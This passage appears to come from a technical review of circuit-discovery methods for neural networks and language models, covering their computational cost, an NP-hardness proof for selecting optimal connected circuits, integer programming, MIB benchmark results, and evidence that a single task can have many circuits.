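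A second experiment varied the replacement values instead of the input. Circuits built using zeros or averages as replacement values were robust in 33% to 63% of cases, while certified circuits of similar size again reached 100%. The longest searches, for CIFAR-10, took about 90 minutes. However, the replacement values came from slightly altered versions of the same image, so components outside the circuit stayed close to their normal values. This is a much milder intervention than using a corrupted sentence that removes the behaviour. In a later experiment, an empty circuit passed in one case.

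That later experiment combined both kinds of robustness on the digit network. Binary search was the fastest algorithm but produced the largest circuits, and a single pass found smaller ones. The search through blocking sets was the slowest, but it showed that some of the circuits from the single pass were as small as possible.

These experiments provide little evidence about connectedness. In a network with fully connected layers, a circuit made of whole neurons has a gap only if it omits an entire layer. The first experiment also used zeros as replacement values, and with zeros a minimal circuit is not guaranteed to be connected.

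### What carries over to language models

Verifiers can handle moderately large image networks, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge. The number of tests is also an obstacle. The certified search on CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds per component. Even if each test took no longer on a language model than on a small image network, a single pass over GPT-2 small's edges would take more than two weeks.

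Anani and colleagues offer a different guarantee that does scale to GPT-2 small. They run an existing method, such as top-k selection with EAP-IG scores, on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the edges that it selects almost every time. With high confidence, each of these edges would remain in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples. The procedure takes about 2.4 times as long as running the method once. For the indirect-object task, the resulting circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG circuits.

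This guarantee concerns stability. It implies neither minimality nor connectedness, since the procedure decides on each edge separately.

However, researchers can find a minimal circuit without a verifier. They can use an ordinary faithfulness test on sample sentences, with replacement values from a corrupted run, and prune until removing any remaining edge would make the circuit fail the test. For a faithful starting circuit of 1,000 edges, this takes at most about 500,000 tests, compared with 528 million for all of GPT-2 small. A path-based method could supply the starting circuit. Pruning might break some of its paths, but the final circuit would be connected because it would be locally minimal.

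## The cost of selecting edges, and of selecting them optimally

The time needed to find a circuit depends mainly on how often the method runs the model. Sorting GPT-2 small's 32,491 edge scores takes a fraction of a second, while running the model once for every edge can take hours. The exception is searching for the best possible connected circuit, which can take a very long time even when all the scores are available.

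### Counting runs of the model

A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients. The table gives the number of passes each scoring method needs for one pair of clean and corrupted inputs.

| Scoring method | Passes per pair of inputs | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per edge | 32,491 forward |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
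| EAP-IG with *m* steps | *m* times as many as EAP | 10 forward, 5 backward for *m* = 5 |

The last row follows He and colleagues, who describe EAP-IG as doing the EAP calculation *m* times. An efficient implementation needs fewer passes, because the corrupted run is the same at every step and the final step uses the clean input itself. It takes *m* + 1 forward passes and *m* backward passes, or six forward and five backward with five steps.

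Selection rules differ in whether they need the model at all.

| Selection rule | Further runs of the model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | None | One sort |
| Backward greedy | None | Finding the best edge into the circuit, *k* times |
| Complete paths (MINAR) | None | One sort and a search for paths |
| ACDC | One test per edge | None |
| Edge Pruning | 3,000 training steps | Rounding the masks |

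ACDC and Edge Pruning don't use scores computed in advance, so their cost replaces the cost of scoring instead of adding to it.

Wu and Barez (2025) timed two of these rules in *Query Circuits* on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. Top-k selection took less than 0.1 seconds at every size. Backward greedy selection took 24 seconds for 10,000 edges, 275 seconds for 100,000 and 730 seconds for 300,000, roughly 2.5 milliseconds per edge added.

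A priority queue, a data structure that keeps its highest-scoring item ready, would make the greedy rule faster. In the pseudocode of Hanna and colleagues, every step collects all the candidate edges again and searches them for the best one. With a queue, each edge enters once, when the node it leads into joins the circuit, and leaves at most once. For *E* edges, the whole search then takes O(*E* log *E*) time, meaning that the time grows no faster than *E* log *E*. Sorting the scores has the same bound.

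### Hours for ACDC, minutes for masks

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU and circuits of about 1,100 edges.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | too slow to run |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |

With 200 examples, ACDC took more than five hours, or 0.58 seconds per edge. Testing the 3.87 million edges of CodeLlama-13B at that speed would take 26 days, and the actual time would be much longer because the model is about 100 times as large. Bhaskar and colleagues did find circuits in CodeLlama-13B with Edge Pruning, but they needed 32 H100 GPUs.

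EAP's running time grows with the number of examples, while Edge Pruning always trains for the same number of steps. EAP becomes slower than Edge Pruning at around 25,000 examples. This matters little in practice, because EAP's circuits were no more faithful with 100,000 examples than with 200.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains masks on nodes instead of edges, from whole blocks of a layer down to single neurons, and compares it with three others on GPT-2 small.

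| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| EAP | 21 s | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |

EAP used so much memory because the program loaded all the examples in one batch, so smaller batches would reduce the figure. Edge Pruning's memory use is harder to avoid because each node receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one stream. A node mask changes a node's output in the same way for all later nodes, so the ordinary stream still works, but node masks don't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues reported, so the four methods may not have run on the same machine.

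Hardware and settings can matter as much as the algorithm. *PAHQ* (2025) speeds up ACDC by doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision. On the indirect-object task, *PAHQ* took 22 minutes and 5 GB of memory, while Edge Pruning took about 3.5 hours and 33 GB for comparable results, both on H20 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues had earlier run Edge Pruning in 46 minutes on an H100. With enough training steps, Edge Pruning's circuits still diverged less from the full model than *PAHQ*'s did.

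Testing edges takes much longer than estimating their effects, even for a single sentence. In GPT-2 Large, Wu and Barez needed about five hours to find a circuit for one indirect-object sentence with ACDC, but less than ten seconds with EAP or EAP-IG.

### When checking the circuit takes longest

When Hanna and colleagues moved to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the slowest step was measuring faithfulness, not running EAP or EAP-IG, and they limited it to 100 examples per task. One set of scores gives circuits of every size, but each circuit needs its own test. In GPT-2 small, they tested at least 17 sizes for each task and scoring method. Each test is also slower than an ordinary run because every node in the circuit has its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, and the computation required grows with the number of nodes.

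Wu and Barez's timings fit this account. Scoring the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a single exam question and then evaluating the circuit took them an average of 4.3 seconds with five EAP-IG steps, 27.9 seconds with 100 steps and 237.5 seconds with 1,000. This works out to about 0.23 seconds per step plus a fixed 3 seconds. With five steps, computing the gradients takes only about a quarter of the time, and evaluation probably takes most of the rest.

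A selection rule that needs only the scores takes little time by comparison. Even a rule that takes several seconds longer than sorting the scores adds little to the total time if the researcher then has to test a dozen circuits.

### Two sweeps for 3,000 seeds

He and colleagues give a bound on the running time of MINAR, which builds a complete path around each high-scoring seed edge. Let the computation graph have *V* nodes and *E* edges. Putting the nodes in order takes O(*V* + *E*) time and sorting the scores takes O(*E* log *E*). Building the circuit from *K* seeds then takes

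O(*K*(*V* + *E*)),

because the algorithm searches the graph for the best path once per seed.

Most of this searching is unnecessary. The forward and backward sweeps that find the best path through a seed edge depend only on the scores, and the scores never change while the circuit grows. The same two sweeps can therefore serve every seed, and building each path only requires tracing the edges that they recorded. With at most ℓ edges on a path, the total after sorting is

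O(*V* + *E* + *K*ℓ).

The largest graph that He and colleagues studied has 99,712 edges, and they used up to 3,000 seeds. A separate search for every seed could examine 3,000 × 99,712 edges, or about 299 million. Two sweeps examine only 199,424. Reading out 3,000 paths would add 30,000 steps even if every path had ten edges, so the total would still be about 1,300 times smaller than with separate searches. Sorting the scores would then be the slowest part of the selection, at around 1.7 million comparisons, and building from complete paths would take hardly more computation than top-k selection.

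The shortcut would fail for a rule that changes the scores as paths are selected, such as one that counts only the edges a path adds to the circuit. Each new path would then change the scores of others, so the sweeps would have to be repeated for every seed. The bound of O(*K*(*V* + *E*)) is reasonable for such a rule, but MINAR doesn't use one.

### Why the best connected circuit is hard to find

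None of these rules guarantees the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given edge budget. Hanna and colleagues describe finding that circuit as "likely NP-hard". If it is, an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a very large class of other problems efficiently, including many with no known fast method. They compare the task to finding a subgraph with maximum flow. The standard maximum-flow problem can be solved efficiently, but this one is harder because the budget limits the number of edges.

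One can prove that the problem is NP-hard by reducing set cover, a standard NP-hard problem, to it. Set cover is the problem of deciding, given *n* elements and a collection of sets, whether some *p* of the sets together contain every element. The reduction turns each instance of set cover into a circuit problem on a graph with an input *s*, one node per set, one node per element and an output *t*.

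| Edge | Where it exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *s* → set | For every set | 0 |
| set → element | If the set contains the element | 0 |
| element → *t* | For every element | 1 |

With a budget of *p* + 2*n* edges, a connected circuit can have a total score of *n* exactly when *p* sets are enough to cover all the elements.

Suppose first that *p* sets cover all *n* elements. For each element, choose one of these sets that contains it, and drop any set not chosen. The circuit has at most *p* edges from *s* to the sets, *n* edges from sets to elements and *n* edges from elements to *t*. Every node except *s* has a parent and every node except *t* has a child, so the circuit is connected. Its score is *n*.

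Now suppose that a connected circuit within the budget has a score of *n*. It must contain all *n* edges into *t*, because only those edges have a positive score. Each element then needs an incoming edge from a set that contains it, which takes *n* more edges. At most *p* edges remain, and each set in the circuit needs one of them to connect it to *s*. The circuit therefore uses at most *p* sets, which together cover every element.

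For instance, take the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Two sets can cover everything, and the matching circuit has two edges from *s*, four in the middle and four into *t*, which uses the whole budget of 2 + 8 = 10. With a budget of nine, the best possible score is 3. The proof also works if we replace each zero with a positive number below 1/(*p* + 2*n*). These numbers would add less than 1 to any circuit's total, so only a circuit with all *n* edges into *t* could reach *n*.

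A transformer has direct edges from the embeddings to every head, which would let an element bypass the sets. The problem is still NP-hard, which can be shown with different scores. Each head is treated as having one input, some of the edges from first-layer heads to second-layer heads have a score of 1, and every other edge in the model has a score of 0. Each first-layer head in the circuit needs an edge from the embeddings, and each second-layer head needs an edge onward. With a budget of *b*² + 2*b* edges, a circuit can score *b*² only if *b* first-layer heads all have score-1 edges to the same *b* second-layer heads. Deciding whether such a group exists is another standard NP-hard problem.

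By contrast, finding the single complete path with the highest total takes linear time. A circuit with several paths is harder because the paths can share edges, so the value of a weak linking edge depends on how many strong edges connect through it.

### Choosing edges by integer programming

Nikankin and colleagues give the problem to a general-purpose solver by writing it as an integer linear program. Each edge *e* has a variable *x*ₑ, which is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, and each node *v* has a similar variable *y*ᵥ. If *a*(*e*) is the score of edge *e*, the program maximizes

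Σ *a*(*e*) · *x*ₑ, summed over all edges,

subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|
| Σ *x*ₑ ≤ *k* | The circuit has at most *k* edges. |
| *y*ₛ = *y*ₜ = 1 | The source *s* and the target *t* are in the circuit. |
| *x*ₑ ≤ *y*ᵤ and *x*ₑ ≤ *y*ᵥ, for each edge *e* from *u* to *v* | An edge can be in the circuit only if both its nodes are. |
| Σ *x*ₑ over edges out of *u* ≥ *y*ᵤ | Every node in the circuit except the target has an outgoing edge. |
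| Σ *x*ₑ over edges into *v* ≥ *y*ᵥ | Every node in the circuit except the source has an incoming edge. |
| Σ *x*ₑ over edges with *a*(*e*) > 0 ≥ *r* · *k* | Optionally, at least a share *r* of the budget goes to edges with positive scores. |

The second constraint rules out an empty circuit. The third prevents the solver from selecting an edge without its nodes, which would let it avoid the requirements for parents and children. For GPT-2 small, the program has 32,491 edge variables, 158 node variables and about 65,000 constraints.

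The example graph with input *s* and output *t* is small enough to solve by hand. The table compares the best connected circuit with what top-k selection and MINAR can find within the same budget. For top-k selection, the budget applies to the edges left after clean-up.

| Edge budget | Best possible score | Top-k with clean-up | MINAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 5 | 28 | 28 | 16 |
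| 6 | 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 7 | 38 | 28 | 38 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The best three-edge circuit is the path *s*→*b*→*d*→*t*. The best five-edge circuit also includes *b*→*c* and *c*→*t*, which add a route through *c*. The best six-edge circuit drops *b*→*c* and reaches *c* through *s*→*a* and *a*→*c* instead. The best circuit of one size therefore may not contain the best circuit of a smaller size. A rule that only adds edges can't find the best circuit at every size, and the solver has to start again for each size.

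### Bootstrapping and the sign of a score

Nikankin and colleagues combined the integer program with two ways of treating positive and negative scores. Selecting edges by magnitude can fill a small circuit with edges that hurt performance. Their positive-negative ratio, the *r* in the last constraint, prevents this by reserving part of the circuit for helpful edges. The ratio also works without the solver. For a circuit of *k* edges, one first takes the *r* · *k* edges with the highest positive scores, rounding up, and then selects the rest by magnitude.

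The other addition addresses edges whose sign is uncertain. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten different samples of the data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others on the indirect-object task. They use bootstrapping to remove such edges. From a dataset of *N* examples, they draw τ new datasets of *N* examples each, allowing repeats, and score every edge on each one. If an edge's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they compute the interval

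μ ± 1.96 · σ / √τ

and keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a set threshold on the positive or the negative side.

This filter is more lenient than it appears. The standard deviation of bootstrap scores already estimates how much a score would vary between datasets, so the usual 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing σ by √τ, with τ = 10, makes the interval about three times narrower. Drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow it further without adding any information to the original data.

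### Higher totals, little extra faithfulness

In early experiments, the integer program raised total scores much more than it raised faithfulness. The table shows validation results on the MIB benchmark when Nikankin and colleagues changed only the selection rule. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

| Task and model | CMD: greedy | CMD: integer program | CPR: greedy | CPR: integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
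| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.041 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.19 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.35 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.140 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The integer program improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in the other three, all on Gemma-2. It raised CPR noticeably only once. Bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six cases, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 on GPT-2 small. But it worsened CMD in four of them, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5. The positive-negative ratio alone cut CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on GPT-2 small, but helped in only three cases.

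For the final test, Nikankin and colleagues paired the integer program with the ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. Each combination beat greedy selection in four of the six cases. The largest improvement in CMD was 0.003, and the largest loss was 0.010.

Nikankin and colleagues attribute the small gain to errors in the EAP-IG scores. A solver can make these errors more harmful, because maximizing the total score favours edges whose scores are too high. Even perfect scores for single edges wouldn't fully solve the problem. The effects of patching edges aren't additive, so the circuit with the highest total score may not be the most faithful.

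Nikankin and colleagues also report that the solver's running time scales poorly with the number of edges, so they tested only three of the benchmark's four models and three of its four tasks. The best ratio differed between models and tasks, so they had to tune it separately for each combination. A practical compromise would be to run the solver only on the highest-scoring part of the graph, though this could remove low-scoring edges that the best circuit needs.

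Wu and Barez use additional compute to test circuits instead of maximizing their scores. To explain a model's answer to one question, they compute EAP-IG scores for the question and nine paraphrases. They build a circuit of the same size from each set of scores, test all ten on the original question and keep the most faithful. For questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, circuits with 5,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges (1.3%) recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. On the astronomy questions, circuits built from the original question's scores alone needed around 100,000 edges to do better than a random circuit.

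This search took 132 seconds per circuit. EAP-IG with 500 steps took 120 seconds and gave worse circuits. Keeping the best of ten favours lucky circuits, but luck doesn't explain most of the gain. When Wu and Barez kept the best of ten random circuits, faithfulness stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

### Hard questions about circuits in general

The set-cover proof assumes that the scores are given and additive. Sorting by score would solve the problem if the circuit didn't have to be connected, so the difficulty comes from connectedness. Adolfi and colleagues studied a different source of difficulty, the behaviour of the network itself. Their circuits are sets of neurons in a multilayer perceptron, and in most of their problems the circuit has to either reproduce the network's output exactly or change it.

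They distinguish local questions, which concern a limited set of known inputs, from global questions, which concern every possible input.

| Question | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a circuit of limited size reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing a limited number of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching a limited number of neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
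| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit for the behaviour? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Which circuit works but fails without one known neuron? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Which patched neurons produce a chosen output, with one of them known to be essential? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |

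An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed answer is easy to check. Finding a circuit for known inputs (the local problem) fits this description, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on those inputs. When the circuit must work for all possible inputs (the global problem), even the check is hard, which puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, generally believed to be harder than NP. Researchers can translate local problems into logical formulas and use satisfiability solvers, which often handle large NP-complete problems well, but an efficient translation of this kind is unlikely to exist for global problems. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why some circuits work on the test data but fail elsewhere.

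Finding a small circuit that reproduces the output remains hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one as close to it in relative size as the researcher likes. Counting the circuits of limited size that reproduce a behaviour is also intractable, so there is no general way to determine how likely a search is to find one.

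The tractable problems have weaker requirements. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one neuron known to be essential, and binary search can find such a circuit in a few tests. To find neurons that respond only to a certain group of inputs, one can run the network on inputs inside and outside that group and compare each neuron's activations with a threshold.

It is hard in general to determine whether the output for a given input would survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a group *H*. The problem is manageable when *H* is small, because a researcher can test every subset of *H*. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a group of 40 has about a trillion.

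All these results concern the worst case, so trained networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their proofs cover neurons in multilayer perceptrons, not edges between attention heads. The proofs still apply to searches for circuits made of individual neurons in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons.

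## Whether the selection rule changes what a circuit explains

A selection rule can affect both how faithful a circuit is and which mechanism a reader sees in it. Benchmarks measure faithfulness, but the mechanism is harder to judge because several studies from 2026 suggest that a faithful circuit may be only one of many for the same behaviour.

### What the MIB benchmark compares

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has four tasks: the indirect-object task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, but leaves a model out of any task where it gets less than 75% right. Entrants search for circuits on public data, which ranges from 110 colour questions to 34,400 additions, and MIB tests the circuits on private data. For the indirect-object task,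 the private sentences use names that don't appear in the public ones.

Entrants to MIB can submit either nine finished circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or a score for every edge. If they submit scores, MIB builds the circuit at each size from the top-ranked edges. Any difference in results between two teams that submit scores therefore comes from the scores themselves.

In November 2025, Arad and colleagues reported the results of an open competition on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods. Nikankin and colleagues worked on selection, and Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined the edge scores of several methods in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025). Their best entry averaged EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and the learned masks of Edge Pruning. The table shows CPR on the indirect-object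 task, where higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | not given | not given |
| Integer program with bootstrapping | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |

Replacing EAP's scores with those of EAP-IG raised CPR by between 0.65 and 1.91. Adding the integer program and bootstrapping to EAP-IG changed CPR by between −0.19 and +0.31, and some of that change comes from bootstrapping, which filters the scores. EAP-IG's CMD was already between 0.01 and 0.04 for this task, so a better selection rule could improve it only slightly. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the more elaborate integer-program entry did worse than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

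Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the averaged scores did best on CPR and the integer program did best on CMD. They did not compare running times.

### Holding the scores fixed

Isolating the effect of the selection rule requires applying several rules to the same scores. A few studies do this for two rules at a time. Hanna and colleagues found greedy growth more faithful than top-k selection, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the integer program barely improved on greedy growth. Elimadi's greedy rule, which keeps the circuit connected, did better than top-k selection, though perhaps mainly for very small circuits. None compares path completion, greedy growth and pruning on the same scores, so it is still unclear whether building from complete paths makes circuits more faithful.

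Another entry by Mondorf and colleagues comes close to testing the selection rule alone for pruning. They ran Edge Pruning with masks that started from EAP-IG's scores. Compared with ranking edges by those scores, this raised CPR on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.37 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.71 in Qwen-2.5, and changed CMD by at most 0.01. But training overwrites the starting scores, so the comparison changes both the scores and the rule.

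Earlier results suggest that the selection rule should help most in small circuits built from poor scores. When the replacement values come from a corrupted run, loose edges have no effect, so a rule that avoids them can include other edges instead. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, clean-up removed few edges from a large circuit built from EAP-IG scores but removed every edge from two small circuits built from EAP scores. A fair test would compare circuits with under 1% of the network's edges and count only the edges that remain after clean-up.

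Testing which rule finds the right mechanism requires networks with known circuits, because even a fair test of faithfulness would not show this. InterpBench provides such networks, each trained to contain a particular circuit. On MIB's measure of how well a method recovers these circuits, random scores get 0.44, EAP-IG gets 0.71, and a version of EAP that uses average replacement values gets 0.78. Yet that version of EAP is much less faithful than EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.29 against 0.03.

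*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also judges its method by the edges it recovers. The method uses sparse regression, without patching, to predict each component's activity from that of earlier components. It recovers InterpBench's circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG. The paper leaves a comparison with learned masks to future work. Neither study varies the selection rule, but InterpBench would suit such an experiment well.

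### Many circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by Chen and colleagues, challenges the assumption that each behaviour has one circuit. Their two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. On eight other tasks and subtasks, pairs of circuits shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges, and every circuit was right at least 91% of the time.

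For the indirect-object task, the two circuits share twice as many edges as two random circuits of the same sizes, which would share about 46. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance.

Removing the first circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 46.2%, and removing the second reduced it to 45.8%, both near the 50% expected from guessing. This is surprising because the second circuit works perfectly alone, and 1,193 of its 1,289 edges remain when the first is removed. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or edges outside the second circuit interfere with it. Training also contributes to the result, since it rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model guessing. The experiment therefore shows that two different circuits can each do the task in isolation, but not that the intact model uses two independent mechanisms.

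Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times and found the same pattern in other methods. They varied the order in which ACDC tests heads within a layer, and they varied the random starting point for Edge Pruning.

| Method | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP, penalty for overlap | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
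| ACDC, zeros outside the circuit | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| ACDC, corrupted values outside | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| Edge Pruning, loss based on the answer | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, loss based on all predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

Circuits from different runs have more in common under stricter conditions. When ACDC used zeros as replacement values, 14% of an average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 49% when the values came from a corrupted run of the model. For Edge Pruning, the figure was 11% when the circuit only had to rank the right answer higher and 45% when it had to match all the model's predictions. Much of the variation therefore comes from lenient tests, though about half of each circuit still varies under the stricter ones.

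EAP has no random element, but Chen and colleagues got different circuits by changing only the names in the sentences. The circuits overlapped less as the number of edges grew.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a roughly independent amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of its edges' contributions. Since there are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges, many of these choices must have nearly the same sum. When the model scores the right answer clearly above the others, these small differences don't change its answer. Under these assumptions, alternative circuits must exist, but a given selection rule may not find them.

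### Three edges that seem to explain a task

The overlap across 20 runs is small but far from random. Even four random circuits of this size would usually have no edge in common, whereas all 20 circuits shared 11 edges despite the penalty for overlap. On their own, those 11 edges got more than 90% of the sentences right. Chen and colleagues searched them for a still smaller circuit and found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%:

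input → first MLP → value of head 10.7 → output.

Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero. The circuit is a single complete path, so it is connected and easy to read. It seems to show the first MLP preparing a name and a later head copying it to the output.

But that reading is probably wrong. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, no edge leads into the head's query or key, so when the removed edges are set to zero, the head must attend equally to every token. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit of "John" more. The circuit would then choose "Mary" because it appears less often, whereas the full model depends on heads that direct attention to the right name.

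Removing any one of these edges leaves the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The path alone can't explain this, because removing one edge already breaks it. The edges must also matter as parts of other paths.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is essential. When they excluded all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task, but it did find accurate circuits when they treated the two word orders ("Mary and John" and "John and Mary") as separate tasks. Counting names works for both orders, which may be why searches for small circuits keep finding this shortcut.

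### Ties, checkpoints and proofs

Even the claim that two circuits are similar can depend on a detail of how the circuits are selected. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers on nine tasks that involve writing proof steps in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four tasks need one logical rule, such as the rule that proves "*p* and *q*" from separate proofs of *p* and *q*, and the other five combine rules. The names and irrelevant premises vary, but the rules are fixed, so differences between circuits can't come from an unnoticed change in the task.

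The main models have eight layers of 128 heads each. Sheng and Fu trained some normally and others with 25% to 90% of their weights held at zero, which tends to make circuits smaller. They compared the ten most connected heads in a normal model's circuits with those in the circuits of a model that had 75% of its weights at zero. On examples that both models solved, the overlap was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads.

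However, many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same. The models had appeared to share a circuit mainly because the program broke ties the same way in both.

Groups of connections gave a similar result. Their overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77.

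Other conclusions were more robust. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit, from a compact core to a wider graph that includes the parts that read and write information. They compared models trained on the full curriculum, only single-rule tasks or only combined tasks before reinforcement learning. For each kind of circuit, the three conditions kept the same order by circuit size when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently. But changing how much accuracy a pruned circuit could lose altered the order in one case.

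They also removed the components that appear in a circuit for combined rules but in none of the circuits for the single rules. In a sparse model, this lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. The role of this group is therefore better established than the identity of any particular head in a circuit.

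Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the type of circuit, the selection threshold, the rule for ties and a random baseline. This also applies to path-based methods, since two paths can have equal totals and a program has to choose between them.

### One task, several mechanisms

If a search finds many circuits for a task, the search may be arbitrary, or the model may handle different examples differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the second possibility by mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which a model reads where several objects are and then names the object in a particular box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B.

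| Examples used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's examples, but the mixed circuit is faithful on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Its faithfulness doesn't reveal that it combines two mechanisms. The model has roughly a million edges, so a 5% circuit has tens of thousands, which is more than enough to contain both.

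Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the sentence, and compared 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version's examples. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did.

The seven pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because a one-way failure can mean that one version needs everything the other does and something more. The criterion for failure is also strict, since any loss of faithfulness larger than the estimated noise counts. But some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

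Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared the scores of all the edges, so the differences he found cannot come from a selection rule. He divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand and scored Gemma-2-2B's edges on each. Linking subtasks whose edge rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher gave roughly five families, such as sums in which the first number is longer. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 gave only one family, which suggests that all the subtasks also use some common parts. The model's accuracy could also differ by more than 20 percentage points when the lengths of the two numbers were swapped.

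Researchers usually average edge scores over all their examples before selecting edges. If the examples use different mechanisms, no selection rule can separate those mechanisms afterwards. Rai and colleagues instead group examples with similar edge scores and find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated examples of the two versions. The resulting circuits showed a clear division between versions in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the examples were split at random. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

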